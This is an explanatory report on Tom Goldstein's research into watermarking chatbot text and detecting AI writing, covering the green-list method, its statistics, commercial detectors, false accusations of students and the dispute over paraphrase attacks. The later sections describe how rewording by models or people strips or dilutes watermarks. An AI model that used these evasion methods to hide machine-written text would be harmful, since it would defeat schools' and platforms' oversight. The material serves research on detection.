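# Tom Goldstein on AI text detection, watermarks and education

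## January 2023: Goldstein's public case for watermarking chatbot text

Tom Goldstein is a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland who works on machine learning and optimisation. The New Yorker had earlier featured him for his "invisibility cloaks", clothing that evades object-detection software, according to TWIML AI's *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein* (2023). Since January 2023 he has told reporters and the public what software can and cannot establish about who or what wrote a text. He argues for watermarking, in which the company that runs a chatbot hides a statistical pattern in everything the chatbot writes. A simple test can later find that pattern, and will almost never find it in a person's writing.

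Schools were the obvious audience for Goldstein's case. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months students were using it to write essays and some schools had banned it. According to Digital Trends' *Here's how ChatGPT could solve its major plagiarism problem*, instructors could hardly tell a student's essay from a machine's, and the available detection tools were too inaccurate to help. Lancaster (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, text generation tools and ChatGPT*, warned that students could use text generators to get marks and qualifications they did not deserve.

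A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and draws one. An *after-the-fact detector* is software that classifies writing as human or machine-written from the finished text alone. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the generating program places in the text as it draws the tokens. Readers can't see the pattern, but software can test for it. Both detectors and watermark tests can mislabel a person's writing as machine-written, an error called a *false positive*. In a classroom, this error can lead to an innocent student being accused. A test's *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts it mislabels.

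### The thread of 25 January

Goldstein described the method in a Twitter thread on 25 January 2023, prompted by OpenAI's reported plan to watermark ChatGPT. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account; Goldstein is its last-listed author. In the thread, he called the favoured tokens a "whitelist". In the paper's later version, they are the *green list* and the rest are the *red list*.

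A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number, converts the last token written into a seed for a random number generator. The generator randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strict version of the watermark, the model must then draw its next token from the green list. That token seeds the next split, and the process repeats until the text ends.

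Detection does not need the language model. Anyone who has the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list at each position in a text from the token before it, then count how many tokens are green. A company can publish both so that schools or social media platforms can run the test themselves. Alternatively, it can add a secret key to the hash and offer the test only through its own server, which makes the lists much harder to work out for someone trying to evade detection.

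In Goldstein's argument for the strict version, half the vocabulary is green at every step, so a writer who doesn't know the lists picks a green token about half the time. The chance of writing N tokens with no red ones is therefore 1/2^N, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens. This figure is a *p-value*, the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high on the test by chance.

He nevertheless called this version "junk". After "SpongeBob Square" the next token has to be "Pants", but the random split will forbid it half the time. "Pants" is a *low-entropy token* here, meaning that the preceding text almost determines it. Code and stock phrases contain many such tokens, and a model that can't write them produces bad text.

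The soft version barely changes the probability of tokens the model is nearly certain of, so the evidence for the watermark comes mainly from places where several continuations were plausible. The program adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token before the scores are converted to probabilities. The conversion uses an exponential function, so the addition multiplies each green token's odds against any red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose "Pants" has a probability of 99.9% and is on the red list, while every alternative is green. Its probability falls only to about 99.3%. Where many continuations are equally good and half the vocabulary is green, the same δ raises the chance of a green token from 50% to 88%.

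Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. They measured how spread out the model's probabilities are with what they called spike entropy, the sum over all tokens of p/(1 + mp), where p is a token's probability and m is a constant fixed by δ and the green share. For a text of a given length, the bound is a fixed multiple of the average spike entropy. With 200 tokens, a green share of one half and δ = 2, it ranges from 100 green tokens, the number expected by chance, when the model has only one possible choice for each token, to 176 when all tokens are equally likely. Their test texts were continuations of news articles with an average spike entropy of 0.807. The bound for these texts is therefore 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5.

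### The 36-token example

Because soft-watermarked text contains some red tokens, the detector has to ask whether the green count is too high for chance. The paper's test is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T the number of tokens and g the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unwatermarked text. The paper mostly flags a text when z exceeds 4.

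Goldstein opened the thread with a 23-word passage and wrote, "We detected it with 99.999999999994% confidence." The passage has 36 tokens. With a green share of 25%, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 9, and the detector found 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so z is 19/2.6, or about 7.3. In the paper, z is 7.4 and the model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion in the thread, but neither discrepancy affects the argument. Goldstein reported a p-value of 6 in 10^14, and his "confidence" is one minus that number.

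The thread's p-value, which implied odds of one in 17 trillion, is too small because it comes from the normal distribution. The exact calculation adds up the binomial probabilities of finding 28 to 36 green tokens, each equal to C(36, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(36−k). The total is about 5 in 10^11, or one in roughly 22 billion. This is nearly a thousand times larger than the thread's figure, but still decisive for any purpose a school could have.

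The bell curve is inaccurate here because the central limit theorem, which justifies its use, limits only the absolute error. An error too small to notice near the middle of the distribution can be far larger than a probability of 10^-11. The binomial distribution is also lopsided when g is a quarter, since the count can fall at most 9 below its mean but can rise 27 above it. At seven standard deviations, its upper tail is much fatter than the bell curve's.

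The discrepancy is modest at commonly used thresholds. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for z above 4, while the exact sum for 200 tokens and a green share of a quarter gives about 6 in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green and 16 tokens all green, the bell curve instead gives about twice the exact chance. For this reason, *WaterSeeker* (2024), a method for finding watermarked passages inside long documents, uses the binomial for any segment under 200 tokens.

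### What the test assumes about text

Replacing the bell curve with the exact sum does not fully solve the problem, because the binomial formula treats each token as a separate draw with probability g of being green. But the lists are only pseudo-random, so the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time it occurs. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name many times accumulates green tokens that add no new evidence, and in the worst case the detector flags a human author. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted this themselves and proposed counting each repeated sequence only once.

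In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran the z-test on 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each, with ten different keys. Earlier work had checked false positives on only about 500 texts. In a million tests per setting, the z-test flagged far more unwatermarked text than its formula predicted, and the gap between observed and predicted rates was worst at the low false-positive rates that matter for accusations. One unwatermarked article, about a genus of insects, received a p-value of 10^-21 because its formatting repeated the same few tokens. By the formula, that is far stronger evidence of a watermark than Goldstein's headline example. The exact binomial test narrowed the gap, and when the detector also scored each combination of context and token only once, the observed and predicted rates matched almost perfectly.

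Goldstein's group reported a milder version of the same finding. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the uncorrected detector produced slightly more false positives than the p-value implied, and ignoring repeats removed the excess. Even then, the model of independent draws is an idealisation, because neighbouring words in real text are correlated. *TANGO* (2026) derives a binomial test for a related watermark and acknowledges that real text meets neither of the conditions that would make such a test exact.

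Goldstein's 23 words are a list of four items, each with a dash, and Fernandez and colleagues single out bulleted lists as a source of repeats. On the pessimistic assumption that six of the 28 green tokens were repeats and the detector dropped them, 22 of the remaining 30 tokens would be green. The exact probability of getting at least that many by chance, without a watermark, is about 4 in 100 million. The example would still be strong evidence of a watermark, but its string of nines would no longer be accurate. A school that took such a string at face value for an arbitrary piece of student writing would be relying on a precision the test did not have in January 2023.

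### The paper's experiments

For their main experiments Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small model from a family that Meta had released openly. They took news-like web texts, cut off the endings and let the model write new ones of about 200 tokens, roughly 500 for each setting. The share of watermarked texts that the test caught depended heavily on δ:

| δ | Green share | Caught at z > 4 | Caught at z > 5 |
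|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 99.8% |

None of these runs produced a false positive. This offers only some reassurance, because zero errors in 500 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, about 200 times the rate the formula gives. The paper's claim that false positives are very rare rested on the statistics above, not on this count.

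The misses were mostly low-entropy text. The test caught every sample in the top three quarters by spike entropy, at δ = 2 and a green share of one half. In one typical failure, the model reproduced a published sports interview almost word for word, and the passage scored z = −1.1, slightly below chance. A template full of dates and time zones scored only 2.4. Watermarking can do little in such cases because a person and a machine would write the same thing.

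Goldstein and his coauthors measured text quality by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a second, larger model. A bigger δ gave a stronger watermark but generally less natural prose. Beam search, in which the program compares several possible continuations before choosing one, avoided most of this loss of quality. With beam search, δ = 2 and a green share of a quarter, the average z passed 5 within 35 tokens. Goldstein had also recommended looking ahead in this way in the thread.

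Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model still gives right answers, so Fernandez and colleagues used six standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. With the green-list watermark, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 20.5 to 19.1, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 32.6 to about 32.2. A rival scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which steers the random draw but leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, barely changed the scores. The phrase "negligible impact" in the Maryland paper's abstract is therefore about right for the larger model but slightly understates the effect on the smaller one.

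The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, gave Kirchenbauer and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award in 2023.

### How the press presented it

The thread spread much faster than the paper. Digital Trends took its headline number, 99.999999999994%, as a sign of how accurately a detector might recognise watermarked ChatGPT text, and remarked that near-100% accuracy would settle the plagiarism question. But the number described one passage from one small model. It was not an accuracy rate, and it does not show what share of watermarked essays a detector would catch, let alone essays from chatbots with no watermark.

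Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review was more careful in *A watermark for chatbots can expose text written by an AI*, published two days after the thread. Goldstein told her that after "beautiful", the algorithm might put "flower" on the green list and "orchid" on the red, and the model would then favour "flower". He also said that someone trying to evade detection would have to change about half the words. Heikkilä also reported the reservations of Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, who had worked on detection at OpenAI. Solaiman called the findings promising, but thought it unclear how the method would carry over to models such as ChatGPT, which was larger than the one tested. Heikkilä added that the method works only if a model's makers build it in from the start.

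The New York Times' *How ChatGPT Could Embed a 'Watermark' in the Text It Generates* explained the idea to a wider audience but got two details wrong. It said the technique inserts "special words" into the text, but the green list consists of ordinary words and changes at every step. It also attributed the paper to researchers at Maryland and OpenAI, but all six authors were at Maryland.

Later in 2023, the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* reported that the thread had more than 1.3 million views. The university's writer explained that Goldstein preferred watermarking because it was "extremely unlikely to make false accusations". Goldstein himself said in the article that knowing exactly what signal to look for makes detection "much easier and far more accurate" than with other types of model.

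## 2023 to 2024: detectors in schools and the risk of false accusations

ChatGPT's text carried no watermark in early 2023, so schools could check essays only with after-the-fact detectors. Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton, had just released one called GPTZero. It measured a text's perplexity and its "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies within a document. Language models tend to use probable words, and do so more evenly than people, so GPTZero treated low, steady perplexity as a sign of machine writing. OpenAI released its own detector in January. According to Mozilla's *Who wrote that?*, it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it that July.

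In February 2023 Goldstein told Wired that he expected such tools to become less effective because they rely on "systematic differences between human text and machine text", while AI companies are trying to make machine text "as close as possible to human text". A watermark avoids this problem because the company adds the difference deliberately and can keep it as the prose becomes more natural.

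By July Goldstein was fairly lenient about the detectors already on sale. In MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023), he commented on a study in which Debora Weber-Wulff, a computing professor at HTW Berlin, and her colleagues tested 14 detectors on 54 documents. On average the tools correctly classified 96% of the human-written texts and 74% of the unedited ChatGPT texts, but they did much worse after light editing. "These tools don't work," Weber-Wulff said. Goldstein, who had no part in the study, agreed that many were inaccurate but said they were "not all a complete disaster". The reporter also paraphrased him as saying that Turnitin had achieved some accuracy with a fairly low false-positive rate.

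Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to schools, had switched on its AI detector that April. It said at first that the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of honest work. By the time Goldstein praised the detector, the company had qualified that claim. Mollenkamp (2023), in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple With 'False Positives'?*, reported that when the tool marked under 20% of a document as AI-written, false positives were more common than Turnitin had believed. Turnitin gave no figure for the increase, but began putting an asterisk beside such results.

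Turnitin has put its false-positive rate at less than 1% for whole documents and 4% for single sentences. If the 4% rate applied to wholly honest essays, a 50-sentence essay would contain two flagged sentences on average, which helps to explain why low scores are unreliable. A study with 54 documents is far too small to confirm the rate for whole documents, and Turnitin later refused to let Businessweek test the tool. Even a rate that Goldstein could fairly call low can produce many false flags when a detector checks millions of essays. Turnitin's detector had processed more than 38 million student essays within a few months, according to TRAILS's *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*. If all of them had been honest, a 1% error rate would have produced 380,000 false flags.

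Two of Goldstein's colleagues at Maryland took different views of detectors in the 2023 University of Maryland article that described his preference for watermarking. Soheil Feizi said that no existing detector was reliable enough for practical use. He was especially worried about false positives in education, because they are more likely when English is a student's second language. Furong Huang agreed that detectors were imperfect but thought they could improve with more training data and by analysing whole paragraphs or documents instead of single sentences. Part of this disagreement is about length, since Feizi's most categorical remark, that nobody can reliably tell who wrote "this sentence", is compatible with Huang's point that weak evidence adds up over a long text. In a television interview described in TRAILS's *Feizi Interviewed by CBS on AI Text Detectors* (2025), Feizi still called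 detectors often unreliable and urged caution in academic integrity cases.

### A million honest essays

In *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, a Businessweek investigation, Davalos and Yin (2024) measured the error rate of two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 application essays that students had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The essays came from a public records request, so the companies could not have trained their software on them. The two services flagged 1% to 2% of the essays as likely AI-written, in some cases with near 100% certainty.

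At Businessweek's rate of 1% to 2%, a million honest essays would produce 10,000 to 20,000 false flags. A watermark test with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of z = 4 would produce about 32, or about 60 by the exact calculation. The Businessweek rate rests on only five to ten flagged essays, so true rates from about 0.3% to 3.6% are compatible with it. The watermark figure is a calculation, and it holds only if the detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

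A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. Northern Illinois University assumed that 2.235 million first-year students in the United States each write ten essays. A false-positive rate of 1% would then produce 223,500 false flags. If the errors occurred at random, an honest student's chance of at least one flag in ten essays would be about 10%, or 18% with a false-positive rate of 2%.

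A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can be wrong in far more than 1% of its flags. Davalos and Yin also ran 305 essays from the summer of 2023 through the same detectors, which flagged about 9%. If the detectors were still flagging 1% to 2% of honest essays, between one in nine and two in nine of the flagged essays would have come from honest applicants. The proportion would be higher in a class where fewer students cheat.

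A professor at the University of California, Davis, accused a student, William Quarterman, of using ChatGPT for a history exam, and GPTZero flagged his answers as AI-written. Quarterman had written them in Google Docs, which keeps a time-stamped record of every change, so he could show the text developing over two or three hours. According to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*, his family also showed that the detector flagged Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and parts of Genesis. They gave him free legal advice, which most students don't have. The accusation did not stand, and he graduated on time.

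### Who gets flagged

Detectors are more likely to falsely flag writers whose ordinary style resembles a machine's, and these writers face that risk with every assignment. Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, got a zero in 2023 after a detector flagged one of her weekly reading summaries. Her teacher told her the detector had flagged her work before. Olmsted has autism and says she writes in a formulaic way. She got the grade changed but was warned that her teacher would treat another flag like plagiarism.

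People writing in a second language have the same problem. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and by non-native speakers of English. Davalos and Yin report that the tools were nearly perfect on the eighth-graders' essays but flagged more than half of those by non-native speakers. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, attributed the difference to perplexity, because non-native writers tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence structures, which makes their prose more predictable. Turnitin and GPTZero have since told Businessweek that they addressed this. Turnitin says that it includes extra writing from under-represented groups in its data, and that its internal tests show no false accusations of such students.

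A watermark test should not have this bias. The green list is random, so plain English is no more likely than ornate English to score high by chance. The exception is a detector that counts repeated phrases more than once, since a formulaic writer may repeat more phrases than most writers do.

### Binoculars

In January 2024 Goldstein's group published *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), which describes an after-the-fact detector that needs no samples of the chatbot's writing. Goldstein is the last-listed author.

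The group started from a flaw in using perplexity alone. A detector is given the essay but not the prompt. If someone asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very improbable without the prompt, so a simple perplexity test will attribute the text to a human.

Binoculars therefore compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity that a machine-written text would be expected to have in the same context. It uses two closely related open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The program first takes the probability that the Instruct model gives to each token in the text, and averages the negative logarithms. This is the text's log-perplexity. Next, at each position, it takes Falcon-7B's probabilities for every possible next token and works out how improbable the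 Instruct model would find those candidates on average. This is the *cross-perplexity*, again on a logarithmic scale. The score is the ratio of the two:

B = average of [−log p(actual token)] / average of [−Σ q(v) log p(v)]

Here p is the Instruct model's probability, q is Falcon-7B's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Human writers tend to choose words that are more surprising than the baseline, and their texts score around 1. Machine text scores lower, and the group set the cutoff at 0.901. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for either human or machine text, but its score was 0.73, so the baseline must have been about 3.0. Because the passage was less strange than its context suggested it would be, Binoculars correctly classed it as machine-written.

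Hans and colleagues reported how much machine text the program catches at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, arguing that wrongly flagging human text causes the most concerning harm. At that rate, it caught 98% of the student essays ChatGPT wrote, 95% of its news articles and 93% of its creative writing. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of every million human-written essays, which is close to the watermark's figure.

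But the experiment could not establish a rate as low as 0.01%. The news collection contained 2,500 human texts, so even one error would have been a rate of 0.04%. Here "0.01%" means that the cutoff was strict enough to produce no errors on those texts, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.12%. The measure also assumes the right cutoff for each collection. The researchers could find that cutoff from the scores, but a school has to set one before it knows who wrote what.

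For non-native writing, the group used essays from EssayForum, a website where people learning English post their work for correction. Binoculars correctly classed 99.67% of them as human, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. The commercial detectors that Liang and colleagues tested did far worse, misclassifying 48% to 76% of non-native essays, though on a different set of essays. Binoculars still flagged about one essay in 300, which is 33 times its headline false-positive rate. The equal result for corrected essays shows that grammatical mistakes made no difference to the score. It is weaker evidence about vocabulary, because the corrections mostly kept the writers' choice of words.

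The group also tried 11 famous texts, and Binoculars wrongly classed three as machine-written, including the US Constitution and the King speech that the detector used by Quarterman's professor had also flagged. These texts appear so often in training data that models predict them almost word for word. The group described the result as consistent with the tool's purpose, which is to judge whether a similar model could have produced the text. That does not establish whether a student actually used one, which is the issue in a cheating case.

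Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the released program on a public collection of texts and got much worse results. It caught 43% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human ones. Abhimanyu Hans, the paper's lead author, suggested that the collection contained too much output from old models, texts of unsuitable length and perhaps texts in other languages. Output from old models could explain the missed AI texts but not the false accusations, and Mozilla found only English in a casual check. Cutting the texts to the length Hans recommended reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%, which is still 40 times the rate in the paper.

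In March 2024 the group tested Binoculars on 129 texts each from GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. It missed 3% of the Gemini texts and 58% of the GPT-4 texts, although it had caught about 90% of an older set of GPT-4 answers.

### Whether Binoculars changed Goldstein's position

The project made Goldstein more hopeful about after-the-fact detection, but mainly for social media. When Binoculars won a university prize in April 2024, he said he hoped such tools would bring "better platform moderation", according to the University of Maryland's *Goldstein Leads Team to Invention of the Year Honors*. He also praised his students' thoroughness, because users need to trust such systems. He did not mention schools. A moderator can use a flag as a reason to look more closely at an account, and a mistake usually harms the account's owner much less than a disciplinary hearing harms a student.

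Hans said in the University of Maryland's *UMD CS Graduate Student Abhimanyu Hans Leads Team* that, in education, the technology was "more about promoting academic integrity than enforcing strict detection". On the program's GitHub page, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues also "strongly caution against using Binoculars (or any detector) without human supervision", and say the code is for academic purposes only.

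The Binoculars paper attributes the success of detectors to current models' imperfect imitation of human writing. Goldstein had told Wired a year earlier that detection depends on this imperfection. His group had found a better way to measure the difference between human and machine text, but there was no guarantee that the difference would last.

### Detectors since 2025

Commercial detectors have improved a good deal since Businessweek's test. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several of them on 1,992 human passages and on AI-written ones. Pangram, a newer service, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on medium and long texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but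 struggled with very short ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three services on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero, but 19 (3.8%) for Originality.ai. A school's risk therefore depends heavily on which product it buys. Pangram and GPTZero also made no errors on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), though the texts came from a public benchmark that the companies could have used in development.

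With only 495 passages, the true false positive rate for Pangram and GPTZero could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 false flags per million essays. GPTZero advertises a rate of 0.08%, a marketing claim cited in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). That would mean 800 false flags per million, a large improvement on 2024 but still 25 times the watermark's theoretical figure.

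A school can undo much of the improvement by how it interprets a detector's results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real admissions essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But they also have a "mixed" label for text they classify as partly machine-written, and counting it as evidence of AI use raised both detectors' false positive rates. For GPTZero, also accepting less confident results increased the rate about tenfold. False positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays.

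These results go against Goldstein's 2023 forecast, at least for ordinary chatbot prose. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors missed at most 0.7% of the text that models wrote from simple prompts, even though the models were far better than those of 2023. The detectors missed much more when a model had samples of an author's writing to imitate. Goldstein's reasoning holds up in that case, since imitation removes the differences that a detector relies on.

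### From detection to misconduct

Even a detector that never made a mistake would not settle what a student did. In September 2026, after Anthropic had announced watermarks for its Claude chatbot, Brian Earp and three colleagues considered what technically perfect detection would establish, mainly in academic publishing (Earp 2026, *Watermarks are not the solution*). A positive result would show that Claude had influenced some of the wording, but not whether it had drafted the passage or edited a human draft, or who had come up with the ideas, arguments and evidence. Earp and his colleagues accept that evidence of a model's involvement can help an investigation, but they object to treating it as a measure of how much the human contributed.

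Ordinary writing software creates the same difficulty for students. Davalos and Yin found that asking the writing assistant Grammarly to "improve" an essay could change a detector's verdict from 100% human to 100% AI, while its spelling and grammar suggestions had only a marginal effect. The detector may correctly identify machine-chosen wording in the "improved" essay, but whether the student cheated depends on the rules of the course. A correct detection comes close to proving a breach if the teacher has forbidden all machine rewriting, but it proves very little if the task is to present research and the teacher allows help with language.

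Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the company's detector does not determine whether the use of AI amounts to misconduct. But according to Moorhouse and Jia's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026), many universities now accept detector scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and some have set a score above which disciplinary action may follow. Others, including Yale, Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and Indiana, discourage or ban the use of detector results as the sole evidence of cheating, and at least a dozen universities have disabled Turnitin's AI detector, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026).

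A record of how a student worked can provide information that a detection score doesn't. Quarterman's edit history showed when he wrote each part of his exam. After her own case, Olmsted began recording her screen while she worked on assignments. By October 2024, Turnitin was developing a service to help students document their writing process, in response to requests from teachers and students.

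## From mid-2023: what happens to a watermark when text is rewritten

In his January 2023 thread, Goldstein cautioned that a watermark will resist removal only if the company implements it properly. Its resistance depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine each green list. With one, as in the thread, an outsider who collects enough of the chatbot's output can begin to work out the lists. With four, that becomes much harder, but changing a single word can reset the colours of several tokens after it, so ordinary editing weakens the watermark more. Goldstein's group later found a four-token version that withstood rewording better than the original. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* acknowledges that someone with the key and a strong paraphrasing model could still remove every trace of the watermark, which is a good reason for a company to keep its rules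 secret.

A user who doesn't know the key can still reword the text, by hand or with another model, until the test no longer detects the watermark. Researchers call this a *paraphrase attack*, and most of the dispute since March 2023 has been about how well it works.

### The challenge from Feizi's group

Feizi and his students were early critics. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues generated 1,000 passages of about 300 tokens with the green-list watermark and had other language models reword them up to five times. They set the test to flag 1% of human texts. The figures below come from a later revision of the March paper, which used newer paraphrasing models.

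The test detected 99.8% of the untouched passages from a 13-billion-parameter model. It detected 80.7% after one rewording by a model built for paraphrasing, and 54.6% after one rewording by an ordinary chat model with 7 billion parameters. Two rounds of rewording brought detection below 50%, and five brought it below 20%. The group's headline result is a fall in detection from 99.3% to 9.7%. These rates would be even lower at the threshold Goldstein's group prefers, which allows about 300 times fewer false positives.

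Rewording sometimes changed the content. Paid raters gave 70% of the paraphrasing model's versions one of the top two grades out of five for preserving the content, but only 35% got the top grade, and the second-best allowed minor factual differences. A student who handed in such a version without checking it would risk introducing errors.

The watermark's advantage over after-the-fact detectors also shrank. In a test with a newer model, the detection rate for a rival watermark fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round of rewriting and to 26.4% after five. The rate for a simple detector based on word probabilities fell from 99.2% to 47.6% over the same five rounds, so it ended higher than the watermark's.

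### What the bound implies

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on every possible detector. They expressed it in terms of *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how far apart human and machine text are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. If the sources write identically it is 0, and if no text could come from both it is 1.

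The share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold gives the formula. With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and with 0.5 the ceiling is 0.875. To catch 90% of machine essays while flagging 1% of honest ones, a school would need a TV of at least 0.89. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that detection could be perfect only if humans and machines could never produce the same text.

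Feizi's group expected the total variation distance to shrink as models improved. Their estimates of it fell with model size, both in toy models and in the four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. But they collapsed GPT-2's vocabulary into five categories to make the calculation feasible, so this is weak evidence about modern chatbots. Recent commercial detectors perform strongly on plain chatbot prose, which suggests that the distance has not yet shrunk to zero.

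The bound is much less of an obstacle for watermarked text, because a watermark is designed to make machine text differ from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the bound can then be close to 1. It becomes an obstacle again after rewording if the paraphraser picks freely among all texts with the same content and so keeps nothing of the original wording. Goldstein's group replied that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser. In their own tests, GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, left traces of the watermark when it reworded text from a weaker model.

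They also argued that the bound misses why detectors fail. Suppose a model gave a single fixed answer to each prompt. Its output would be very unlike human writing, so TV would be large, but an outsider who didn't know the answers would still struggle to recognise them. A detector needs a usable description of how the model's text differs from human writing, and a watermark provides one.

### More text, more evidence

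A group that included Furong Huang objected that the bound, as Feizi's group applied it, considers one sample at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, considered a detector that sees *n* independent samples, all from the same source. The distance between the two collections then approaches 1, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially with *n*. So detection is always possible with enough text, unless human and machine text are exactly alike. The number of samples needed is on the order of

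(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

which means that halving the distance quadruples the amount of text.

The mathematics is sound, but it suits a social media account better than an essay. Chakraborty and colleagues' example is a Twitter account with many posts, whereas a student hands in one essay and may have written only half of it. The group extended the result to text whose parts depend on each other, but the best possible detector still has to know the exact probabilities of human and machine text, which nobody knows. *Who Wrote This?* also cautions that, although a longer text may contain more evidence, the formula for a single text does not guarantee that the error will approach zero.

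### Goldstein's answer

Goldstein's group tested the idea on watermarks in June 2023. They assumed the user knew that a text was watermarked but not how. A 7-billion-parameter model continued web texts using a watermark with a green share of a quarter and δ = 2, and GPT-3.5 or a purpose-built paraphrasing model then reworded the results. Each setting had more than 500 watermarked and 500 human texts. AUROC was above 0.999 before rewording. Afterwards it was still above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started with 600. GPT-3.5 shortened the 600-token texts to about 300 on average, which made the test harder.

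These figures are less reassuring than they look, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a school can use only the strictest. If the scores of human and reworded texts followed bell curves of equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 20% of the reworded texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with 0.9 would catch about 30%. The scores of reworded texts probably vary more than those of human texts, which would raise these percentages. Even so, the two Maryland groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, especially since Goldstein's group reworded each text only once.

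The group also pasted watermarked passages into human documents. In the paper's introduction, they report an AUROC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a 600-token human text, but in the results section they report less than 0.85 for 600-token documents that were a quarter watermarked, and less than 0.7 for 200-token ones. They do not reconcile the figures. A modified test that searches for the most suspicious stretch of text did much better when only a tenth of the document was watermarked, though it needed its own threshold because searching many stretches produces more false alarms.

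The watermark did better than competing methods on these mixed documents. On fully reworded text, searching a database of all the model's past output for similar passages worked as well as the watermark or better.

For the hardest test, 14 graduate students reworded watermarked answers by hand. The group told them to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, barred them from using AI tools and offered $100 gift certificates to the three best. The students evaded detection better than both machines, but the detector still caught their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. For two of the students, about 250 tokens were enough.

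The watermark survived because people who reword a text still reuse parts of it. Names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to stay, and a long word may consist of several tokens. Wherever a token and its predecessor both survive, the token keeps its colour, and the writer can't tell which pairs are green. The new wording is green only at the chance rate, so it dilutes the evidence without cancelling it. If each token is more likely than chance to be green by a proportion ε, the test should succeed after about

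T = z²(1 − g) / (ε²g)

tokens, where g is the green share. For 800 tokens, a green share of a quarter and a z of 4.26, which corresponds to 1 in 100,000, ε is 0.26. On average, then, about 31.5% of the reworded tokens were green instead of 25%. In a 20-token sentence, that is little more than one extra green token.

### What 800 tokens means for a 500-word essay

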